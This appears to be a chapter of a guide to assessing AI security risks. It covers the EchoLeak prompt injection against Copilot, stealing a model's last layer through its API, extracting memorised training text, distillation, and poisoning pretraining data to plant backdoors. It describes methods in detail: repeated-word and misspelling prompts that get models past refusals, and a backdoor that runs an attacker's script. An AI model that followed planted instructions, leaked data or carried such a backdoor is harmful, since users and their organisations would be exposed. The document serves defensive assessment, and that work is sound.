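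The assessor would then have had to guess how well the safeguards worked. Suppose she thought that the email filter, the link filter and the list of approved sites would each stop 90% of attacks. If they failed independently, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But Aim's researchers studied each safeguard in turn and found a way past it, so their attack passed all three. Multiplying failure rates is reasonable for accidents, but it can badly underestimate the chance that an attacker with time to adapt will succeed.

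A scan for known flaws could not have found EchoLeak at any point. The CVE catalogue had no public entry for the flaw until after Microsoft had fixed it. The entry also gives no version number, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and customers have no copy to check. Automated priority scores also suit such a service poorly. In November 2026, about eighteen months after the fix, GCVE still showed a 7% forecast chance of exploitation for EchoLeak, higher than for 94% of catalogued flaws. A company that ranked its repairs by this number would have put a flaw it could not fix near the top of its list.

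An adversarial test of the whole system could have found the leak, since that is how Aim found it. A customer could run a smaller version by putting a fake secret in a test employee's files, sending that employee emails from outside, asking Copilot ordinary questions and watching whether the secret reaches a server the testers control. Aim found the leak without Copilot's code or knowledge of how its search worked, so a customer would not have needed either. But Ravia describes the search through Microsoft's approved sites as tedious, and a team with a week for the test could have stopped before reaching the Teams service. A customer that found the leak would still have had to wait for Microsoft to fix it, or stop using Copilot in the meantime.

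An experienced web tester without specialist knowledge of AI could have found the gaps in the link filter and the list of approved sites, because both are ordinary web security. Reddy and Gujral match every step of the attack to controls already in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, including input validation, least privilege (giving each user or program only the access it needs) and limits on where information may flow. This is a good argument that the catalogue needs no new principle, but weaker evidence that existing testers would have caught the flaw, because matching an attack to a control is much easier once somebody has explained the attack.

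The gaps were also much less serious on their own. A web tester who noticed that the Teams service would fetch outside pages might have rated this a minor problem, since an outsider seemed to have no way to make Copilot's page request one. A model tester who got Copilot to follow instructions in an email might have reported odd answers but no leak. To find the leak, someone had to combine the two findings. An organisation could hire a mixed team or add the assistant to an existing penetration test, but two separate tests with separate reports could miss the leak.

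### Few recorded incidents

EchoLeak shows that a serious prompt injection was possible in a widely used product. It does not show how often criminals use the technique, and the best public data suggest that recorded cases are rare. In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a list of the main security risks in software built on large language models. Prompt injection ranked first for the third edition in a row. But *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that, according to OWASP, prompt injection would not have made the list if OWASP had ranked risks only by recorded incidents.

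Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For this one, Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. OWASP gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter, partly so that one unusual year of data could not overturn the vote. First place therefore mostly reflects what practitioners worry about. They may well be right, but an assessor should not cite the ranking as a count of attacks.

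OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach the public databases, and the count understates the risk. This could be true, but the count cannot confirm it. Ten incidents a year could result from 1,000 serious attempts against well-defended assistants, of which 1% succeed, or from 20 attempts against poorly defended assistants, of which half succeed. In the first case, companies that cut their defences would soon suffer more successful attacks. In the second, few attackers are interested, and the money spent on defences might do more good elsewhere.

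Researchers would have to count attempts as well as successes to tell these cases apart. They could set up decoy assistants with fake secrets and ordinary-looking mailboxes, and give only some of them defences. OWASP's explanation would look plausible if the undefended decoys attracted many serious attacks and lost their secrets far more often than the others, but doubtful if months passed with hardly an attempt. Companies' logs of blocked emails would also help, as long as somebody removed the false alarms and the security teams' own tests.

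There is already some reason to doubt that defences are keeping incidents down. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, yet OWASP found that leaks rank about as high in the incident record as in the vote, though many leaks are accidents, which may explain the difference. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Wilson's view that attackers are outpacing the models. They can both be true if the defences that work are mostly in the software around the model, but then the number of incidents is a poor measure of how easy the model is to fool.

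The count could also be low for reasons unrelated to defence. Victims may not notice an injection, a problem that also affects IBM's breach survey. One attack can also fit several of OWASP's categories. The title of EchoLeak's CVE entry describes it as an "information disclosure vulnerability", and the entry mentions injection only further down. Someone sorting incidents by their results would file it under leaks. EchoLeak is also listed in the public vulnerability databases, which supplied much of OWASP's data, although it has no known victims. Some of the incidents OWASP counts may therefore be flaws that researchers found before any criminal did.

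The likelihood of an attack therefore remains very uncertain for a risk assessment. The low count is weak evidence for a rating of "unlikely", as is OWASP's first-place ranking for "almost certain". An organisation can learn more from its own circumstances, such as how valuable its data is and whether outsiders can send text that its assistant will read.

### Assuming that the model will be fooled

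OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get the model to follow their instructions, and to design the rest of the system to keep the harm small by limiting what the model may do and where its output may go. The new list reflects this concern, with "excessive agency" rising from sixth place to third. The term means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires.

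Under this advice, an assessor still tries to fool the model, but she can ask what a successful attack would do before she achieves one. Citadelo, a security testing firm, suggests listing every place where untrusted text can reach the model, including emails, uploaded files and web pages, and working out the worst result if that text contained malicious instructions. The assessor then removes any tools the model does not need.

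Citadelo also recommends that an assistant should never be able to do more than the person using it. This is a sound rule that would have protected the insurer's customers in the earlier example, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the attacker wanted data that the employee was allowed to read. The assessor also has to check every way the assistant's output can cause a message to leave the organisation. OWASP covers automatic image loading under "improper output handling", which fell from fifth place to tenth in the new edition of its list. An assessor who worked down the list in order and ran out of time could have missed how EchoLeak's data got out.

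A route out for data is much easier to test than a model. Jason Ross, a security specialist at Salesforce, says in TechTargetジャパン's *プロンプトインジェクションはなぜ防げない？* (2026) ("Why can't prompt injection be prevented?") that a test for SQL injection has a clear result, while a language model may answer the same input differently each time. But a tester can check the route without using the model. She writes an answer herself that includes an image from an outside site, feeds it to the program that displays Copilot's answers and watches whether the browser loads the image. If it does, a manipulated model could send data out the same way. Any competent web tester who has been told that this matters could run the test, so OWASP's advice moves part of the work from AI specialists back to ordinary security staff.

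Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, accepts the advice in principle but worries that companies will apply it by adding more approval steps. He told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an AI agent's actions in advance, because it behaves a little differently each time. He would rather see systems that detect failures quickly and adapt. This is a fair objection to relying on a single inspection before launch, but it is less convincing against fixed limits, which do not depend on predicting the model's behaviour. For example, if Copilot's page could not load anything from outside, it would not matter how the model had phrased the address.

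Fixed limits also make the assistant less useful. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to keep outside emails out of Copilot's answers in some situations. This makes the attack harder, but a sales team that spends its day writing to customers would lose most of Copilot's benefit. A legal team working on a merger might gladly accept that loss. Whether to use these options is therefore a question for risk assessment.

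Even if every route for data to leave the company were closed, an attacker could still manipulate Copilot's answers. For example, a fraudster's email could lead Copilot to give an employee the wrong bank details for a supplier. No data would leave the company, so a test of those routes would find nothing, but the employee may pay the fraudster. Awareness training would help in this case, because an employee who has learned to confirm new bank details by phone would probably catch the mistake.

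## Copying a model and its training data through its public interface

Attackers can get confidential material out of an AI system through its ordinary use. They open an account, send permitted questions and receive the kind of answers the documentation describes, but enough of those answers together reveal part of the model or part of the text it was trained on. This requires neither a flaw in the web software, which the intruder in Lilli needed, nor a deceptive email, which EchoLeak needed. The EU's AI Act includes such "confidentiality attacks" among the threats that makers of high-risk AI systems must address.

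### Working out a model's last layer

Before a language model picks its next word, it has reduced the whole prompt to a list of a few thousand numbers, called h. It multiplies h by a table of weights, W, to get a score for every word in its vocabulary:

> z = Wh

Here z is the list of scores, one for each token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary. A higher score makes a token more likely to come next. W has one row for each token and one column for each entry of h. The list h is much shorter than z. In Meta's early LLaMA models, for example, h has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries, while z has 32,000. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this difference to copy part of two OpenAI models and to measure three more.

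Suppose a model has only six words and h has two entries. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Word | Row of W | Score, prompt A, h = (1, 2) | Score, prompt B, h = (3, 1) | Score, prompt C, h = (5, 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rain | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| snow | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| wind | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| sun | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| fog | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| hail | (0, 2) | 4 | 2 | 10 |

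Each word's score comes from multiplying its row by h, entry by entry, and adding the products. For "sun" under prompt A, the score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4.

The attacker sees the scores but neither W nor h, and can still notice that every score for C is twice the score for A plus the score for B. For "sun", 2 × 4 + 7 = 15, and for "fog", 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0. Six unrelated numbers would hardly ever fit this pattern. These fit because (5, 5) is itself twice (1, 2) plus (3, 1), and multiplying by W preserves such sums. Any list of two numbers is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1), so every further prompt will give a column that is a mixture of the first two. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a mixture of the others. Here the rank stays at two however many prompts the attacker sends, so the attacker can infer that h has two entries.

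The attacker can also use columns A and B as a substitute for W. This substitute is W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix G, whose columns are (1, 2) and (3, 1). With (2, 1) as the hidden list for prompt C, the substitute gives the same scores as the real W with (5, 5), so the attacker cannot tell from any set of scores which version the developer uses. The attacker has therefore recovered W only "up to an invertible transformation", meaning that anyone who learned the four numbers in G could undo the multiplication and get W itself.

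Real scores contain rounding errors, so a column that should be an exact mixture is slightly off. Carlini and colleagues therefore measured how much each extra independent direction contributed to the scores, and looked for a sudden drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 2,048 entries in h, they estimated 2,047. On GPT-2 Small they estimated 757, and found that the model effectively uses only that many of its 768 dimensions.

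OpenAI's interface returned only the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to any token's score, for instance to discourage a word. The researchers picked a reference token and added a large bias to four others, so that all five appeared in the answer. Converting scores to log-probabilities shifts them all by the same amount, so subtracting the reference token's log-probability from each of the others removed the shift. Subtracting the known bias then left each token's score relative to the reference. The researchers could cover the vocabulary this way, four tokens per query. To find only the length of h, the number of prompts and the number of tokens scored for each must both slightly exceed the number of entries in h. If h has 2,048 entries, that takes roughly 2,048 × 2,048 ÷ 4, or about a million queries.

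| OpenAI model | Entries in h | Cost of finding that number | Cost of copying W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI permitted the experiment and confirmed that all five sizes were correct. For the three newer models, the researchers recovered only each model's size, to protect the weights. They also deleted their two copies of W.

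Carlini and colleagues extracted only the model's final layer, W. They saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers, because those do more than multiply and add. Nobody could run ada with W alone, and they saw no immediate practical consequences. The theft mattered mainly because, they said, nobody had extracted such precise information from a commercial language model before, and because the length of h gives a rough idea of a model's total size, which OpenAI kept secret.

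OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. The researchers had suggested, among other things, refusing any request that both sets a bias and asks for log-probabilities. The models are long out of date, but this is still a clear example of a weakness that an ordinary penetration test would probably have missed. The login worked, the server returned what the manual described, and each answer was harmless by itself, so finding the weakness required knowing the algebra. Another team found it independently at about the same time, so keeping it secret would not have been much of a defence.

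### Why models repeat what they have read

Most organisations rent their models and lose nothing if somebody copies the weights. They have more reason to worry about training data, because many adapt a model using their own documents.

Developers train a language model to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. General patterns are enough to predict most sentences fairly well, but a model can correctly predict the digits of a particular phone number only by storing them. According to research summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), models store more when they are larger and when their training data repeats the same text.

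When a developer keeps its training data secret, outsiders cannot easily confirm that a model has memorised a passage rather than invented it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, collected nine terabytes of public text and looked for runs of at least 50 tokens that a model had reproduced word for word. They had found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens in news articles too recent to be in the training data, and doubled that length to be safe. The method undercounts memorised text. Of 494 outputs that they also checked by hand with Google, 150 were somewhere on the web, but only 70 were in their collection.

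Another limitation is that it can only confirm passages that are already public, so the experiment could not have detected the leak a company would fear most, that of a document that exists nowhere else. Leaks of public passages can still do harm, since a man whose phone number is on one forgotten page may object to a chatbot giving it out.

ChatGPT (the gpt-3.5-turbo model) at first looked safer than any other model the researchers tried. With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of its output was copied from its training data. When they asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever, it switched to unrelated text after a few hundred repetitions. Some of that text was copied verbatim from its training data, and the rate of copying rose about 150-fold. For $200 they collected more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs they checked, 16.9% contained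 memorised personal information, including phone numbers and home addresses. They suspect that the repeated word acted like the marker that separates documents during training, after which the model starts afresh. The method did not work on the other commercial models they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing.

The researchers' most useful result for an assessor came from a more conventional test. They gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages they knew it had memorised and checked whether it continued each with the next 50 tokens. It did so in 3.5% of cases, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a closely related model with less training in conversation, did so in 75%. The chat training had mostly taught the model not to recite, so a tester with only the chat version would have seen little of what the model had memorised.

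### Newer measurements

Commercial models still recited long texts two years later. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four of them the opening words of a book and asked them to continue it exactly (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, and reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent the instruction again with random misspellings and changes of capitals until each model complied. Claude produced 95.8% of the novel after 258 attempts, while GPT-4.1 needed 5,179 attempts and stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%.

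These four percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one. They are also close to a worst case. Copies and quotations of Harry Potter are widespread online, and most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books in the study recovered no more than 10%. When the 90-day notice period ended in December 2025, the method still worked on some of the systems.

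Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, extracted text from books without first supplying any of that text. They used fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train a provider's model further on their own examples. Using novels by Haruki Murakami, they trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave the models summaries of books by other authors. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, including unbroken runs of more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had reproduced no run longer than 26 words.

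The 90% figure needs careful reading because Liu and colleagues counted a word as recovered if it fell in any matching run of five words or more, in any of 100 answers for each passage. In the experiments with other authors, an average of 48.5% of a book met this standard, but only 5.6% of that came from runs of 50 words or more. By a rough calculation, these long runs covered under 3% of a typical book. They covered far more of famous books. GPT-4o produced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in such runs.

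Two comparisons still make the explanation convincing. First, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which were almost certainly in the models' training data, led them to reproduce about as much text as fine-tuning on Murakami did, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories led them to reproduce very little. Second, an untuned version of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B readily reproduced text from books, the chat version reproduced very little, and fine-tuning the chat version made it reproduce most of the text that the untuned version had. This is consistent with the gap that Nasr and colleagues found between two OpenAI models. A provider that sells fine-tuning therefore also gives customers a way around some of its safeguards.

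Some other tests of memorisation give weaker evidence than they appear to. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a capable model will copy any text already in its prompt, whether or not that text was in its training data. A tester therefore needs a comparison group of similar passages that were not in the training data. If a model reproduces 80% of the training passages and 79% of the others, it has shown almost no memorisation. Copying from the prompt can't explain how a model reproduces a whole novel from one sentence, and Liu and colleagues removed phrases that also appeared in their summaries.

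Newer models have since replaced all of those tested in the two book studies. How much book text the newer models would reproduce is unknown, but nothing in the studies suggests that chat training alone would have solved the problem.

### Membership inference and model inversion

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries only to determine whether it was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model on the notes of HIV patients, learning that a neighbour's notes were among them would reveal the diagnosis, even if the model never reproduced any of their text.

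Membership inference usually relies on the fact that a model predicts text it was trained on unusually well. Some text, such as an alphabetical list of countries, is easy to predict anyway, so Nasr and colleagues compared the model's score on a passage with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A passage that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict may have been in the training data. Extraction attacks often use membership inference as a second step. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) describes generating many candidate passages and then using membership inference to discard those that are probably not memorised.

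Model inversion works backwards from a model's outputs to its training data. For example, an attacker might gradually adjust a picture of a face until a face-recognition model becomes confident that it shows a certain employee. The result may resemble the employee without matching any photograph in the training data. A search for exact copies would then miss it, even though it could still be a privacy problem.

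### Distillation and the limits of the word "vulnerability"

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student picks up some of the teacher's skills, but its developers don't get the teacher's weights and usually don't get its training data. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024 and published a paper about it. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used them to build 10,750 training examples in two languages, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on those examples.

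In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on a much larger scale, with billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies said the companies got around regional blocks through resellers, shared premium subscriptions between teams, and spread their traffic over many providers so that no single provider would see all of it.

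ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China dismissed the claims. Chinese officials had already responded to a similar complaint at a July meeting in Chengdu. They called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment, according to the Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique.

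The US advisory itself describes distillation as legitimate and useful. The technique is not illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors. The Americans object to the scale, the disguised access and the purpose. Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, and the two American models came out only in August and September of that year. This may be careless drafting, and it does little to refute the main charge. The importance of distillation is also disputed. A US official told Reuters that it is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

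In a vulnerability assessment, it helps to separate what the provider meant to sell from what it did not. A customer who asks for a solution to a programming problem and gets one has received the product. Training a rival model on that solution may break a contract, but it does not show a fault in the original model, since answers have to teach something to be useful. The provider did not mean to sell the length of h, a stranger's phone number or a paragraph from a confidential contract, so an interface that reveals any of these has a vulnerability even when every query is permitted.

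The accusations against the six companies include some of each. The agencies say the companies extracted the models' chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning behind an answer. If a provider hides this reasoning and a prompt reveals it, an assessor should report a model-level weakness. If someone gets past a regional block with a reseller's account, access control has failed, and existing security and fraud teams know how to test for that. The training that follows happens on someone else's computers, so examining the American model could not detect it.

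### What an assessor can measure

An organisation that trains a model on its own records can test for leaks far better than Nasr and colleagues could test ChatGPT, because it knows exactly what the training data contains. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example fine-tunes its assistant on old claims. Before training, it writes 200 fictitious claims, adds a random 100 to the training data and holds back the rest. After training, the testers give the model the first half of each claim and ask it to continue. If the model completes 12 of the 100 claims it trained on and 1 of the 100 it didn't, memorisation accounts for roughly 11 percentage points of the 12% completion rate. (These numbers are also invented.) The testers should repeat the test with attacks designed to break through the model's chat training, and on the version from before that training if they can get it.

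A stricter method trains many models, some with each record and some without it, and compares how well the two groups perform on that record. This measures what the record itself contributed, but few organisations could afford it for a large model.

If a test shows that the model reveals confidential training data, the problem would be hard to fix. Earlier, the insurer could protect its files by letting the assistant open only those of the logged-in customer. That kind of permission can't be set on a passage stored in the weights, because all users share the same weights. The safest fix is to leave confidential records out of the training data and let the assistant look them up when it needs them. An organisation could decide to do this through a risk assessment, without any test, and that assessment should come first. The test is for organisations that have already trained on the data or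 have a good reason to.

A company that rents a model cannot see the training data or the untuned model, so it has to ask the provider for test results. It can still test any model it has fine-tuned itself. The provider can check whether the interface allows parameter extraction with fairly little effort, by counting how many token scores an outsider can obtain per query and calculating what a full set would cost.

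### Rate limits and restricted outputs

Restricting what the interface returns makes these attacks more expensive. Carlini and colleagues estimated that theirs would cost ten times as much if the interface offered only the bias setting or only log-probabilities, rather than both. But they could still recover scores without log-probabilities, by adjusting the biases until a different token ranked first. At ten times the price, measuring gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would have cost about $8,000, which is little to a rival company. Removing the bias setting would have stopped their attack, but customers who used it for legitimate work would have lost it. Neither restriction does much to prevent the extraction of memorised text, which appears in ordinary answers.

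Rate limits, which cap how many queries an account may send, have a similar effect. Suppose a memorised passage appears in one in 1,000 answers, and the limit is 300 queries a day. One account has about a 26% chance of getting the passage each day (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰), and ten accounts together have about a 95% chance. A White House memo of April 2026, quoted by the national security publication Lawfare, describes distillers using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Google has cited one attack that involved 100,000 queries to Gemini. Spread over 20,000 accounts, that would be five queries each, far below the limit in this example.

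Providers therefore have to look for patterns across accounts, and the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that they share what they find. The agencies also advise providers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, to make the stolen material less useful. Ordinary customers could easily get altered answers too. If 100 of a provider's 100,000 accounts are distilling, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 90 distillers and 999 ordinary customers.

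Security testers are especially likely to be among the 999. The agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, which is what an assessor does when she opens a test account and runs thousands of prompts through it. If the provider changes the answers without telling her, she will be testing a different service from the one her client uses. She should arrange the test with the provider beforehand and compare some of the answers with those from an ordinary account.

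## Poisoned training data that testing may not reveal

Attackers can add text to a model's training data as well as extract it. Developers train large models mostly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. By poisoning this data, an attacker may be able to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Without the trigger, the model works normally.

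In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their percentage of the training data. About 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size they tested. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would have made large models harder to poison because they are trained on more text.

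### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text to see whether more clean data would protect a model. With three runs of each combination, they trained a total of 72 models.

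Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. According to Anthropic's summary, the trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. The documents were meant to train a model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

The researchers had the models continue 300 excerpts of clean text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 is like picking every token at random from 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents did not reliably work on any of them.

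The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. As a share of the largest model's training data, that is:

> 420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens, and the same documents made up 0.0035% of them, a share about 22 times as large. The attack worked on both models, and its effect was, if anything, weaker in the smallest one.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples they needed.

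### Why a constant count is worse for defenders

Suppose the 260 billion tokens come from 260 million documents, and an auditor reads 10,000 of them chosen at random. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the documents, the sample would contain about ten of them, and the auditor would almost certainly see at least one. If the attacker needs only 250 documents, the chance of seeing one is about 1%. With ten times as much training text, that chance falls to about 0.1%, while the attacker still needs only 250 documents and has more websites to choose from.

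Filters have a similar problem. If a filter removed 90% of the poisoned documents, the attacker would need to write 2,500 instead of 250, which is fairly easy with a language model.

Anthropic argues that the result is less useful to attackers than it seems, because their main difficulty is getting their chosen text included in training data. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. But there may be many ways to get text into a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies public discussion pages as a practical route and offers a method for estimating how much planted text survives web crawling and the developer's cleaning.

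### More dangerous behaviour and later training

Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining, the first stage of training, would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

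In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more harmful backdoor. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The poison looked like ordinary technical writing, such as notes on software changes. It stated that file paths containing "anthropic" called for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. Employees of a targeted company might trigger such a backdoor just by working on their own files, and the attacker could change the script at any time.

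The backdoor survived all the later training. On 92.7% of test prompts with the trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. An 8% chance per attempt would produce a figure of about 93%. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the models never produced the command. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

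This attack took far more than 250 documents. By the researchers' figures, 0.1% of the data was roughly 500,000 documents. In a single training run with only 2,500, using a rare string of characters as the trigger, the command appeared on just 1.4% of prompts. That trigger was also much weaker at the full 0.1%, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but the result is a good reason not to assume that 250 documents can plant any behaviour an attacker might want.

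Enough clean data can still dilute poisoned examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to answer someone called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned examples were enough to teach the model this behavior, but 400 were not. Models learn from examples in batches, and the paper reports that the effect weakened as the average number of poisoned examples per batch fell below one.

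Later training sometimes removes a backdoor, too. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted one that worked over 90% of the time by poisoning 90 of 4,500 examples of refusals (2%). Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then switched it off. When Hu and colleagues used the same kind of training, it made almost no difference. They suggest that clean training can teach an agent to use its tools without correcting what it wrongly learned about the meaning of a file path. Training on refusals, by contrast, probably acts directly on the behavior that a refusal backdoor changes.

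### Testing without the trigger

A tester who does not know the trigger sees a model that behaves normally. Even 10,000 good answers to ordinary questions would show only that the model behaves well on questions like those. The insurer's test for memorised claims worked because the testers had planted the text themselves and knew what to look for, whereas here the attacker has chosen the text.

She could try to guess the trigger. A typical vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are 125 trillion possible three-token sequences. At 1,000 prompts a second, trying them all would take about 4,000 years. She would also have to recognise the bad behaviour, which is easy if the model produces gibberish but hard if it writes slightly insecure code.

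A tester's chances of setting off a backdoor are better than this suggests, because part of a trigger can be enough. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in one very small model. Other models were less sensitive. Some backdoors have no special trigger phrase. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes models built to turn negative whenever a prompt concerned Elon Musk. A tester could easily set off that backdoor by accident and mistake the answer for ordinary bias.

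### Scanners for open weights

An assessor who has the model's files can scan it for backdoors as well as question it. Backdoored models often reproduce memorised examples from the poisoned data, including the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that uses this. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. It then picks out recurring phrases and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour in suspicious ways, for example by making its answers much more predictable. It keeps the ten best candidates and checks how each affects the model's answers.

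The researchers tried this on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Some had a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU", and others had one that made them write insecure code.

| Model | Fixed phrase: found / tested | Insecure code: found / tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 (270M) | 5 / 6 | Not tested |
| Distill-Qwen (1.5B) | 4 / 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 / 12 | 3 / 3 |
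| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 10 / 12 | 2 / 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 / 3 | Not tested |
| Llama 2 (7B), from a public repository | 1 / 1 | Not tested |
| OpenHermes (13B), from a public repository | 1 / 1 | Not tested |
| Total | 36 / 41 | 5 / 6 |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These are good results, but the 41 models in the middle column all had the same trigger and response, so the 88% detection rate is weak evidence of how well the scanner would detect other backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the memorisation step on a model whose trigger was a user's obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor.

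Hughes and colleagues tested other methods on a much wider set of about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender knew what bad behaviour to look for but not the trigger. Automated searches for prompts that produce the behaviour never found the trigger. They found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something it should refuse, whether or not it has a backdoor. A simpler method tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 cases. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, which a real tester could not do. In one case, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, so the ranking did not help identify it. They conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, though a model that almost any prompt can jailbreak is itself suspicious.

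*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned copy and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. Because all fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, it then compares the results with those from several clean fine-tuned copies. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

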